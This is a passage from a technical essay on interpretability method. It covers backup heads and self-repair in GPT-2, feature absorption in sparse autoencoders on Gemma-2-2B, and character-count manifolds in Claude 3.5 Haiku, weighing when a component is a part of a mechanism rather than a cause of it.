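Faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. One circuit alone is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing it from the model leaves the other working. GPT-2 has a milder version of this problem. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did.

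The mechanism includes MLPs as well as the 26 heads, and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place throughout these tests. Removing any one of the MLPs after the first did little harm, but removing all of these together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

### Removing the name movers

Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, although they have the largest direct effect in favour of "Mary". Wang and colleagues then used path patching on the damaged model and found other heads that had begun to raise the score of "Mary". They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, using a cut-off that they call arbitrary. Four of the eight closely resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John".

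*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that two processes make up for the loss of the name movers. The negative heads lower the score of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. If the name movers add 3 to the score of "Mary" and the negative heads respond by subtracting 2, removing the name movers lowers the score by only 1, because the subtraction stops too. The negative heads account for 39% of the compensation in this task. Backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied. Without the name movers, they attend to it more and copy it.

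Researchers call such compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's own term

The head's own term is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct word. If this term is 0.5 and ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call the term a "direct effect", but it is a part of the score, like the frequency terms in the modular addition network. Self-repair is therefore the difference between the part of the score that a head makes up and the head's effect on the score.

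They found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, mostly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot from one word to the next. Sometimes the score of the correct word even rose when they removed a head that had been adding to it.

Some self-repair occurs even when there are no later heads or MLPs to compensate, because the model rescales the running total before it computes the scores. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the total, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct word scores 15, including 0.5 from the head, and rescaling raises what is left by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's contribution on average. No other component replaces the head in this case,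 so not all self-repair is evidence of spare parts.

It isn't clear why the backup heads exist. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might favor models with spare components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed compensation in models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, which suggests that "backup" describes their role in this one task. They speculate that an earlier component writes a signal that a name needs copying, and that the first head able to copy it does so and clears the signal. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, those heads did start copying names. But previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way, so the idea won't apply to every head.

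### Kidneys and spare heads

The backup heads resemble the spare kidney in the example from Craver and colleagues, except that both kidneys normally work, while most backup heads do little until the name movers are removed.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* explains the distinction with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, the breakage is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's rock preempts Billy's. The kidneys resemble the simultaneous rocks, and the name movers resemble Suzy's rock in the second case.

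Researchers can find preempted components by removing the ones they already know about and looking again, as Wang and colleagues did. When two components overdetermine an output, removing either one alone has no effect, so researchers may have no known component to start from and have to search through combinations. The paper notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that do the same job usually add to each other's effects, so removing one still has a small effect.

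The philosophical criteria disagree about the backup heads in the intact model:

| Criterion | A name mover | A backup head |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual manipulability | Part, if a small change in the answer's score counts | Undecided: the task affects the head, but removing the head changes little |
| Matched interlevel experiments | Part, if a small change counts | No verdict, since failing a sufficient condition proves nothing |
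| Lying causally between input and output | Part | Part only to the extent that it already copies names |
| No de-coupling, with the logit difference as the whole | What it writes is a part | What it writes is a part, however small |
| Independent fixability | Distinct from the answer, so it can be a cause of it | The same |

The no de-coupling criterion gives the clearest answer, but the answer isn't very informative. Every head that writes anything towards "Mary" or "John" contributes a term to the logit difference, so the criterion includes many more than 26 heads.

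A researcher could instead remove the name movers before testing a backup head, which would then pass the inhibition test. This would show that the head is part of the mechanism in the damaged model. In the intact model, the head is present but not yet part of the mechanism.

### Causes that don't form a chain

The backup heads also show why a circuit diagram can mislead. A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* gives a standard example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder makes her duck, and ducking saves her life, but the boulder isn't the reason she survives, since she would also have survived if it had never moved.

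Ablating the name movers in GPT-2 is like the boulder example. The ablation makes the backup heads copy "Mary", and their copying keeps "Mary" ahead of "John". But the ablation doesn't explain why the model prefers "Mary", because the model would have preferred "Mary" without it.

The inference from A to C is safe if every route from A to C goes through B, and A can put B into any of its possible states. A single head or neuron will rarely meet these conditions, because information can usually bypass it. The paper therefore advises reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim only about the two components it connects. Sums don't have this problem, because if a number is a term in a head's output, and that output is a term in the running total, the number is also a term in the running total.

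Requiring every component to affect the final output creates the opposite problem, because it can leave out the causes of an intermediate feature. In a published circuit for Pythia-70M, a small language model, a layer 3 feature that helps to continue numbered lists seemed to have no causes in earlier layers. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* repeated the search but measured effects on that feature instead of the output. It found a chain from features for particular numbers in layer 0, through number sequences in layer 1, to increasing sequences in layer 2.

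### Many circuits for one behaviour

If different sets of components can produce the same answer, it may be a mistake to look for a single circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

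They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with all other neurons and connections removed. Of these, 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found 535.8 consistent readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if you count both 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if you count only 2 as "on". Both readings fit the recorded values, and every neuron with such a choice multiplies the number of readings for the circuit.

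Méloux and colleagues also tried choosing an algorithm first and then searching for neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tested only two algorithms for XOR but found 159 mappings with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 working circuits. These results don't show that language models have the same problem to the same degree, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears with scale.

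Whether a given neuron is a part then seems to have no single answer, because it can belong to some of the 85 circuits and not to others. The best reply is that running a circuit by itself shows only that it is enough to produce the behaviour, not that it is everything the network uses. In the imaginary model with two identical circuits, either one passes this test, and so do both together. The model uses both circuits, and the completeness standard picks out the pair, so these are not three rival accounts of the model's parts. More generally, the network's weights are known exactly. Once researchers have specified the behaviour, the inputs, what replaces a removed component and how large an effect has to be, there is a fact about whether removing a given neuron, alone or with others, has such an effect.

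This reply is convincing for neurons and heads, but less so for the variables they encode. The 159 mappings had already passed a test that involved intervening on the intact network. Some may not really conflict, since a network can carry the same variable through several layers, and Méloux and colleagues count each location as a separate explanation. But two algorithms both scored perfectly, so someone could know exactly what every neuron does and still not know which algorithm's variables the neurons make up.

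Whether GPT-2's backup heads count as parts of the mechanism depends on the behaviour in question. They count under the completeness criterion because it covers what the model does after researchers have removed other heads. Most of them hardly matter to how the undamaged model arrives at "Mary".

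## First-letter features in sparse autoencoders: broad and narrow latents

GPT-2's architecture fixes its attention heads. The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) come from a second round of training on a finished model's recorded activations, so it is less clear that they match anything the model keeps separate. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from spelling, a latent that fires on words beginning with S but not on the word "short".

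In full, an SAE computes its latents' activities f and the reconstruction â from an activation vector a as follows:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is ReLU or something similar. For a single latent, the first line becomes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · a + bᵢ)

and the latent adds fᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction. The input direction eᵢ determines when the latent fires, and the output direction dᵢ determines what it adds. Training sets the two separately, so a latent can fire on one thing and write another.

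### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues gave the language model Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by an unfinished line such as "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the residual stream at the token "dog" and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the first letter from it. Then they searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, for latents that also identify the first letter.

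No SAE's latents matched the probe. In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds to variants of that one word, such as "SHORT".

The output direction of latent 1085 points slightly towards S, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the S probe. That is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S-words, so the two latents add similar amounts of the S direction.

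Ablating latent 1085 on "short" lowered the score of the right letter by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. Chanin and colleagues then removed the S direction from latent 1085's output and ablated the rest. This had no significant effect, so the model had used the S direction inside the narrow latent to answer.

They call this feature absorption, and distinguish it from feature splitting, which is less troublesome. In a layer 0 SAE, "starts with L" splits into one latent for lowercase l and another for uppercase L, and adding the two together gives a good detector for the letter. A researcher could guess that a letter might split by case, but would be unlikely to guess that a detector for S fails to fire on "short".

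### How to detect absorption

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the latent that best tracks the letter, and add further latents as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This picks up ordinary splits.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
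3. Estimate how much ablating each latent would change the model's answer on those tokens.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect beats the runner-up by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average absorption rates, which they plot but don't list, were higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with fewer active latents per token, and showed no obvious pattern by layer.

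Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at the data, though they say a fair range of values would work as well. The count is probably too low, since it misses cases where two latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to the last token and ablations at the original word have almost no effect.

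### Why training produces the hole

Suppose A is the direction for "this word is 'short'" and B is the direction for "starts with S". Both have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation is B on "Sam" and A + B on "short". The obvious SAE would have one latent for A and one for B, and both would fire on "short".

In a different pair, the narrow latent has input direction A + B, a bias of −1 and output direction A + B. The broad latent has input direction B − A, no bias and output direction B.

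| Word | Activation | Narrow latent | Broad latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sam" | B | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | B |
| "short" | A + B | ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 | A + B |

The reconstruction is perfect for both words, and only one latent fires on each. Since SAE training penalises activity, this pair beats the obvious one. If "short" makes up 1% of tokens and other S-words 9%, the obvious pair has an average total activity of 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11, and the new pair has 0.10. (Many SAEs force output directions to have length 1. The narrow latent then has to fire at about 1.41 on "short", which is still less than 2.)

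Chanin and colleagues prove a general version of this using a slightly different narrow latent, which reads only A. They let a number δ run from 0, for no absorption, to 1, for full absorption. The expected activity is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability of the narrow and broad features together and p₁₀ is the probability of the broad one alone. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, so the training loss always falls as δ rises.

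They also trained SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the SAE learned a latent for feature 0 that switched off whenever feature 1 was present.

Absorption can be partial. In a test where the broad feature's strength varied, the broad latent still fired at 0.22 when both features were at full strength, but stopped firing once the broad feature dropped to 0.75. Partial absorption also appeared when the narrow feature occurred without the broad one 5% of the time. Absorption even occurred in an SAE that had no activity penalty and instead allowed a fixed number of latents to fire. Such an SAE can use any latent it saves to reconstruct something else.

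In the example, removing the narrow latent's output on "short" subtracts A + B and leaves nothing, so the first letter is lost along with the word. The narrow latent's output includes the direction B, but its activity does not include the broad latent's activity, since the two latents never fire together.

### Latents at one site don't cause each other

In recordings, the broad latent "starts with S" turns off whenever the narrow latent "short" turns on, so a researcher could easily infer that the narrow latent suppresses the broad one.

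The broad and narrow latents are both functions of the same activation vector, a. The formula for the broad latent contains a but not the narrow latent's activity. Neither latent can cause the other in the same forward pass, because the network does no computation between them that an experimenter could block. They depend on each other only in the sense that both depend on a.

Two edits to the activation for "short" show this. The first subtracts the narrow latent's output, A + B, which leaves an activation of 0. The broad latent still does not fire, although it should have if the narrow latent had been suppressing it. The second edit subtracts only A from the original activation. This leaves B, and the broad latent fires, so the A in its input direction had kept it from firing.

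Some SAEs contain causal relations between latents. In a TopK SAE, only the k largest latents stay on, so raising one can turn another off. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tried an encoder that runs for five steps, with the value of one latent at one step affecting other latents at the next. These relations are in the SAE, which is a separate program from the language model, and the language model has no such steps at that site.

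### Steering one latent and reading another

Steering a latent can still change the reading of another latent at the same site, through the same kind of overlap as between any two directions. Adding s times the output direction of latent i to the activation changes the input to latent j by

s(eⱼ · dᵢ)

Because each latent has separate input and output directions, the effect need not be the same both ways.

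In the example, adding the narrow latent's output leaves the input to the broad latent unchanged, since (B − A) · (A + B) = 0. Adding the broad latent's output raises the input to the narrow latent by (A + B) · B = 1. On "Sam", the narrow latent was exactly at its threshold, so this increase switches it on. Someone who steers towards "starts with S" would see the "short" latent activate and might conclude that the first feature causes the second. On a word with neither feature, the same steering would raise the narrow latent's input from −1 to 0, so it would stay off.

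An experimenter could avoid the overlap by adding ½(B − A) instead of B. This raises the broad latent by 1 and leaves the narrow one unchanged. But it changes the activation on "Sam" to 1.5B − 0.5A, which has a negative "short" component that neither word produces.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the first letter that Gemma-2-2B gives, by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and turning on the latent for another letter. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the edit worked well on average, but it succeeded completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption may be one reason, since the S latent is already zero on "short" and setting it to zero changes nothing.

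### Instantaneous causal links

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, take the opposite view of features at one site. They treat the activation at a token as a linear mixture of features z, and let features of the same token cause one another:

zᵢ(t) = Σ Bᵢⱼ(τ) zⱼ(t − τ) + Σ Mᵢⱼ zⱼ(t) + noise

The B terms are links from earlier tokens, and the M terms are what Song and colleagues call instantaneous causal links. They fitted the model to activations from Pythia-160M. In the fitted model, one instantaneous link runs from a feature for months, such as "March", to a feature for full dates, with a coefficient of 0.02. Another runs from a feature for the volume number in a legal citation to one for the volume number together with the series, with a coefficient of 0.23.

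The links within a token may not form loops, and the noise terms must be independent. Song and colleagues then prove that the features and the links can be recovered from recordings, up to the order and scale of the features, if four more assumptions hold:

- The probability density of the features, given earlier ones, is smooth and positive everywhere.
- Earlier features change that density in enough different ways.
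- The links are sparse, so that no feature has a neighbour connected to all of its other neighbours.
- Two linked features of the same token never have exactly the same causes at earlier tokens.

The proof assumes that the density is positive everywhere, which means every combination of feature values can occur. But "short" can't occur without "starts with S", and a full date presumably can't occur without a month. The proof therefore doesn't cover pairs in which one feature implies the other, and the difference between a part and a cause matters most for these pairs.

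Independent fixability requires that interventions can set distinct variables to every combination of values. Whether the features meet this condition depends on how many the autoencoder has. Each activation vector in Pythia-160M has 768 numbers. In the autoencoder with 768 features, the mapping between activations and features can be inverted, so an experimenter can produce any combination of feature values and the condition is met. The examples above come from an autoencoder with 3,072 features. With a linear encoder, setting 768 of these determines the other 2,304, so the features fail the condition as a group, although almost any two of them would meet it.

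Passing means only that two features can be cause and effect; whether they are depends on what happens when someone changes one of them. In the invertible version, each feature's output direction is at right angles to every other feature's input direction, so raising "month" by 1 in the activation changes "full date" by exactly 0 at that site, whatever M is. In the larger version, "full date" may change, but by the overlap between the output direction of "month" and the input direction of "full date", not by the coefficient.

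The links from earlier tokens have a similar problem. A transformer's activation at one token and layer doesn't feed into the next token's activation at the same layer, since attention carries information only to later layers. (When a model writes its own text, the earlier activation can also affect the later one by changing which word comes next, but Song and colleagues recorded a fixed body of text.)

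On a more charitable reading, an instantaneous link might summarise something that happened in earlier layers, where a month feature helped to produce a date feature. This reading fits Song and colleagues' description of the features as hidden factors that generate the activations. It would be an ordinary causal claim between layers, and overwriting the month feature at the earlier layer would test it. The coefficients alone can't support it, because a common cause would produce the same pattern. A later essay, *Understanding Language Models 2* (Song, 2026), describes same-token links as dependencies such as co-occurrence, mutual constraint or local composition, and puts testing by intervention last in the order of work. Co-occurrence is a correlation, and composition sounds more like parthood than causation.

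Modelling these links also does little to remove absorption. On SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, the method's absorption score was 0.0139, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary ReLU SAE and 0.0280 for a TopK SAE (lower is better).

### Taking "Einstein" apart

If a latent's output direction can contain other features, it should be possible to separate them. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the output directions of another SAE instead of on activations. It rewrites each direction as a sum of a few simpler ones. Chanin and colleagues cite an "Einstein" latent that breaks down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E", among other pieces.

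The pieces are parts of the output direction in the arithmetic sense that B is part of A + B. This doesn't show that the model uses them as units, since most such sums are approximate and a large enough set of directions can approximate almost anything. The interesting finding is that a few pieces are often enough and many of them make sense.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) used meta-SAEs to argue that SAE latents aren't atomic. Latents in a large SAE often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. Leask and colleagues also tested whether SAEs are complete by moving latents from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents already there. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

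Small SAEs therefore leave out some features, and large ones contain compound latents, so neither provides a unique list of basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for basic units another way or choosing whatever SAE size suits the task. This seems right, though a direction that splits into two isn't always a bad unit. Even if a model represents colour and shape separately, "red triangle" could be the most useful latent for someone studying road signs.

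### The model's parts or the training penalty

Decompositions like these might reveal parts that the model uses, or they might mostly reflect what SAE training rewards. An ordinary ablation doesn't help decide between these explanations, because removing the "short" latent removes the S direction in either case.

The artificial data are good evidence that the penalty can be responsible, because the SAE merged two of the four features even though they were separate by construction. Gemma-2-2B is the same whichever SAE a researcher applies to it, so if the absorption rate rises with the number of latents in the SAE, the way the latents divide up the activation must depend partly on the SAE.

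But the S direction doesn't seem to come from the penalty. The probe that found it had no penalty on latent activity, and ablating latent 1085 had no effect once its S component was removed. Most likely, the model uses an S direction at "short", and the SAE combined it with the rest of the word in one latent. Removing only the S direction from the activation at "short" would test this. The model should then fail to name the first letter but still handle the word's meaning correctly.

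The evidence for "Einstein" is weaker. In an informal test on GPT-2 small that covered only three cities, researchers replaced some pieces of a "Tokyo" latent with pieces of a "Paris" latent. One swap changed the model's preferred language for Tokyo to French and its preferred currency to the euro, but did not change the country or continent. This suggests that some pieces have their own effects. But the researchers could not edit many other combinations of attributes separately, and a piece that seemed to represent words ending in "-us" could help make the model place Tokyo in France.

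### Stability across training runs

If latents were the model's own units, training the same SAE twice should find the same latents. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs several times on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, and at most 40 could fire on any one token. They paired latents from two runs by output direction, then checked whether the paired latents fired on the same tokens.

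| SAE | Similarity of output directions | Overlap in which latents fire |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK (latents may be negative) | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| AbsTopK with a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| The same, with the five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The overlap is the number of latents that fire in both runs divided by the number that fire in either. For the standard TopK SAE, an overlap of 0.398 corresponds to about 23 of the 40 active latents matching. So two runs can learn fairly similar directions and still differ in which features they detect in a given word. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen even with identical directions, because some sets of directions allow several equally good ways to rebuild the same vector.

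*Understanding Language Models 2* reports the more optimistic result that well-chosen TopK SAEs can reach high consistency between runs, and argues that researchers should establish this consistency before they look for causal structure. But it recommends measuring consistency by comparing the learned directions, which Nelson and colleagues show isn't enough.

They also give conditions under which two runs must nearly agree. Reconstruction must be good, latents that fire together must have sufficiently distinct directions, and the latents must occur in varied enough combinations. The last condition means roughly that, for each latent, some pairs of tokens share that latent and no other.

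The obvious latents for "short" and "starts with S" break this last condition, because two tokens that share the first always share the second. The absorbed pair satisfies it because its latents never fire together. An SAE could therefore be perfectly stable and still absorb features every time. Stability is a reasonable minimum for calling a latent a feature of the model, but it can't distinguish the model's own divisions from ones the penalty reliably produces.

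### Whether the model needs a latent

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the narrowest latents, those that respond to one word and its variants, as latent 1085 does. They used six models and three families of SAEs, which different groups had trained with different recipes. They subtracted each latent's output from the activation and measured the model's score for that latent's word. The score fell significantly more than it did for comparison latents in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer.

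On Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, removing a latent in a late layer usually lowered the word's score far more than removing one in an early layer, but early removals disrupted the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much. This fits the difference between a part and a cause, since a late latent's output is nearly a term in the final score, while an early latent affects the score mostly through later layers.

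Cho and colleagues chose latents whose output directions resemble the word's own input vector, and this choice alone may produce some drop in the word's score. They compared these latents with others that resemble the vector to a similar degree, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

The results also depended on the SAE. After an ablation, Cho and colleagues applied the model's output weights to the activation at that same layer to see how highly the word still ranked. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 96% to 98% of latents with the LlamaScope family, and for 62% to 71% with GemmaScope on the two Gemma-2 models. They call this recovery and take a high percentage to mean that other features compensate.

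"Recovery" is a misleading name, since the network computes nothing between the ablation and the reading. The word ranks highly because the rest of the activation vector still points towards it. In GPT-2, backup heads change their output when the name movers are ablated, but here the other terms of the sum were already present before the ablation. A high recovery figure could mean that the model stores the word redundantly, or that the SAE has spread one direction over several latents.

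The paper's abstract describes the contrast between GemmaScope and LlamaScope as holding on the same base model, but the GemmaScope results come from Gemma models and the LlamaScope results from Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The comparison within a single model is between GemmaScope and another family, BatchTopK. For latents matched by word, BatchTopK latents had larger effects on later layers and on the word's final rank. When Cho and colleagues changed only the activation function of an SAE on one layer, the difference reversed, although this test covered only 142 latents and the result was moderately significant (p = 0.036). They suspect that the rest of the training recipe explains the difference between the families, and advise anyone who switches to a different family of SAEs to repeat the ablations.

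## Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku: many features for one quantity

Some properties a model tracks are yes-or-no, such as whether a word starts with S, but many are amounts. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools tend to divide an amount among several features, each responding to part of the range. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found such a family of features for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, and worked out how the model uses the count.

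The task is to break lines in text with a fixed line width. In one prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with its space, so the model should produce a newline first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. The model receives tokens, not characters, and the prompt never states the line width, so the model must infer both the width and the current line's length from the text.

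### Ten features and one curve

Gurnee and colleagues re-wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for features whose average activity varied smoothly with the number of characters since the last newline. They found ten using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. One feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. For most counts, two features are active.

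They also averaged the layer-2 residual stream over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 vectors. Six directions account for 95% of their variance, according to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. In these six dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three. Rebuilding the averages from the ten features alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

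The model stores the count along a curve that bends through a few dimensions, even though a linear probe can predict the count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. The curve keeps neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay about the same length. Fitting 150 distinguishable points on a straight line would require some very long vectors, and giving each count a separate direction would use many dimensions.

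The curve is the set of points that different character counts produce, and no single run contains all of it. At any one token, the activation is a single point. The point's parts can be its six coordinates or, approximately, the outputs of the active features. None of the ten features causes another, as with other latents at a single site.

### From the count to the line break

The model gets from tokens to a newline in five steps:

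1. **Counting.** Attention heads in the first two layers use the last newline as a reference point. One head attends to it for about the first four tokens of a line and meanwhile writes towards counts of 5 to 20. Once it stops attending to the newline, it writes towards a count of about 40, with a correction for long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.
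2. **Measuring the width.** A partly different set of heads counts the characters between one newline and the next, and writes the result at the newline token.
3. **Comparing.** "Boundary heads" attend to the newline when the count is slightly below the width.
4. **Estimating what remains.** Several boundary heads respond at different distances from the end of the line, and their outputs add up to an estimate of the characters remaining.
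5. **Deciding.** Later layers combine this estimate with the length of the likely next word.

The comparison relies on the curve's shape. The query holds the count, the key holds the width, and the head attends most where their dot product is largest. If counts and widths both lay on a circle, at 2 degrees per character, a count of 42 would be at 84° and a width of 50 at 100°. Without any adjustment, the dot product would peak when the count equals the width, which is too late. If the head's weights rotated the counts forward by 16°, the dot product would peak with 8 characters left, whatever the width. If the count and width were each a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would have no such peak.

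In Haiku, the similarity between the count and width vectors never exceeds about 0.25 in the residual stream. After a boundary head's weights transform the vectors, their similarity is almost 1 where the count is just below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no pattern.

A single boundary head can't determine how many characters are left, because a head that peaks at 8 would respond equally to 3 and 13. In Haiku, one boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, but adding the outputs of two others with different offsets separates the two cases. A two-dimensional subspace holds 92% of the variance in the resulting estimates.

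To determine whether to break the line, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the next word's length in nearly perpendicular directions. If you plot characters remaining horizontally and word length vertically, "aluminum" is at (8, 9) and "tin" is at (8, 4), and a diagonal line separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a dividing plane of this kind predicts newlines with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

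These steps contain both causal and constitutive relations:

| Statement | Relation |
|---|---|
| The early heads' activity sets the count at the current token | Causal |
| The vectors those heads write add up to a point on the curve | Constitutive, apart from a smaller contribution from MLPs |
| The ten features' outputs add up to that point | Constitutive, but approximate |
| The count and the width determine a boundary head's attention | Causal |
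| The boundary heads' outputs add up to the characters remaining | Constitutive |
| The characters remaining and the next word's length activate a feature that predicts a newline | Causal |

### Moving the count

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues ablated its subspace in an early layer. The model's loss rose a lot when the next token was a newline and very little otherwise. They also changed the count in the aluminum prompt:

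new activation = original − average at count 42 + average at count c

Making this edit in three neighbouring layers at the last two tokens changed whether the model broke the line, even when the edit was limited to the six-dimensional part. The same kind of edit also worked on the two-dimensional representation of the characters remaining.

A change to the text can also disrupt the count. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt disrupted the newline prediction, although the line length stayed the same. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had a moderate effect, and strings that diverted more of these heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. These results are further evidence for the causal route in the first step.

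Other models have similar curves. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found one in Llama-3.1-8B, where three directions account for 96.8% of the variance among the averages. Ablating these directions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while ablating three random directions had little or no effect. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that other open models have features with hill-shaped responses to position. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer through training. Ablating its count subspace has no effect at first and does more damage as the curve forms.

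All of this is good evidence that the state in the subspace is a cause of line breaks. It doesn't show whether the curve or the features are more basic, because each swap moves the state from one point on the curve to another and changes several features at once.

### Changing one feature and leaving the rest

Suppose the model represents the count as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the features for counts of 40, 60, 80 and 100 point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). At a count of 50, the features for 40 and 60 both have an activation of 0.71, so the state is (0.71, 0.71).

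| Starting count | Edit | New state | Nearest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Delete the 60 feature | (0.71, 0) | 40, but the vector is too short |
| 50 | Raise the 60 feature to 2 | (0.71, 2) | About 56, but the vector is too long |
| 40 | Add the 80 feature at full strength | (0, 0) | None |
| 40 | Add the 80 feature and delete the 40 feature | (−1, 0) | 80 |

Only the last edit produces a state that the model would reach on real text, and it changes two features. The third edit produces a state that represents no count, because the two features cancel out. The first edit, deleting the 60 feature, would give a less confident estimate of 40, since Gurnee and colleagues treat the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate and the length of the vector as its confidence.

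Haiku's ten features share six dimensions and overlap, so real edits would be messier. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that steering with single features is often unreliable because it pushes the state off a curve instead of along it. They offer this to explain earlier failures and didn't test it by steering single features. Gurnee and colleagues report swaps of the whole count but no edits to individual count features.

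### Circles of weekdays and months

The closest experiments on real models involve circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange weekdays in a circle, and months in another. They also proposed a test for whether a multi-dimensional feature is really several simpler ones. A feature is reducible if you can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits into two pieces, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

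- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- **Mixture:** the feature is a mix of two kinds of case that never overlap, and in one of them b is always zero. An example might be dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction.

The two coordinates of a point on a unit circle aren't independent, because if the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one has to be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't change this. Also, no straight line passes through most of the circle's points.

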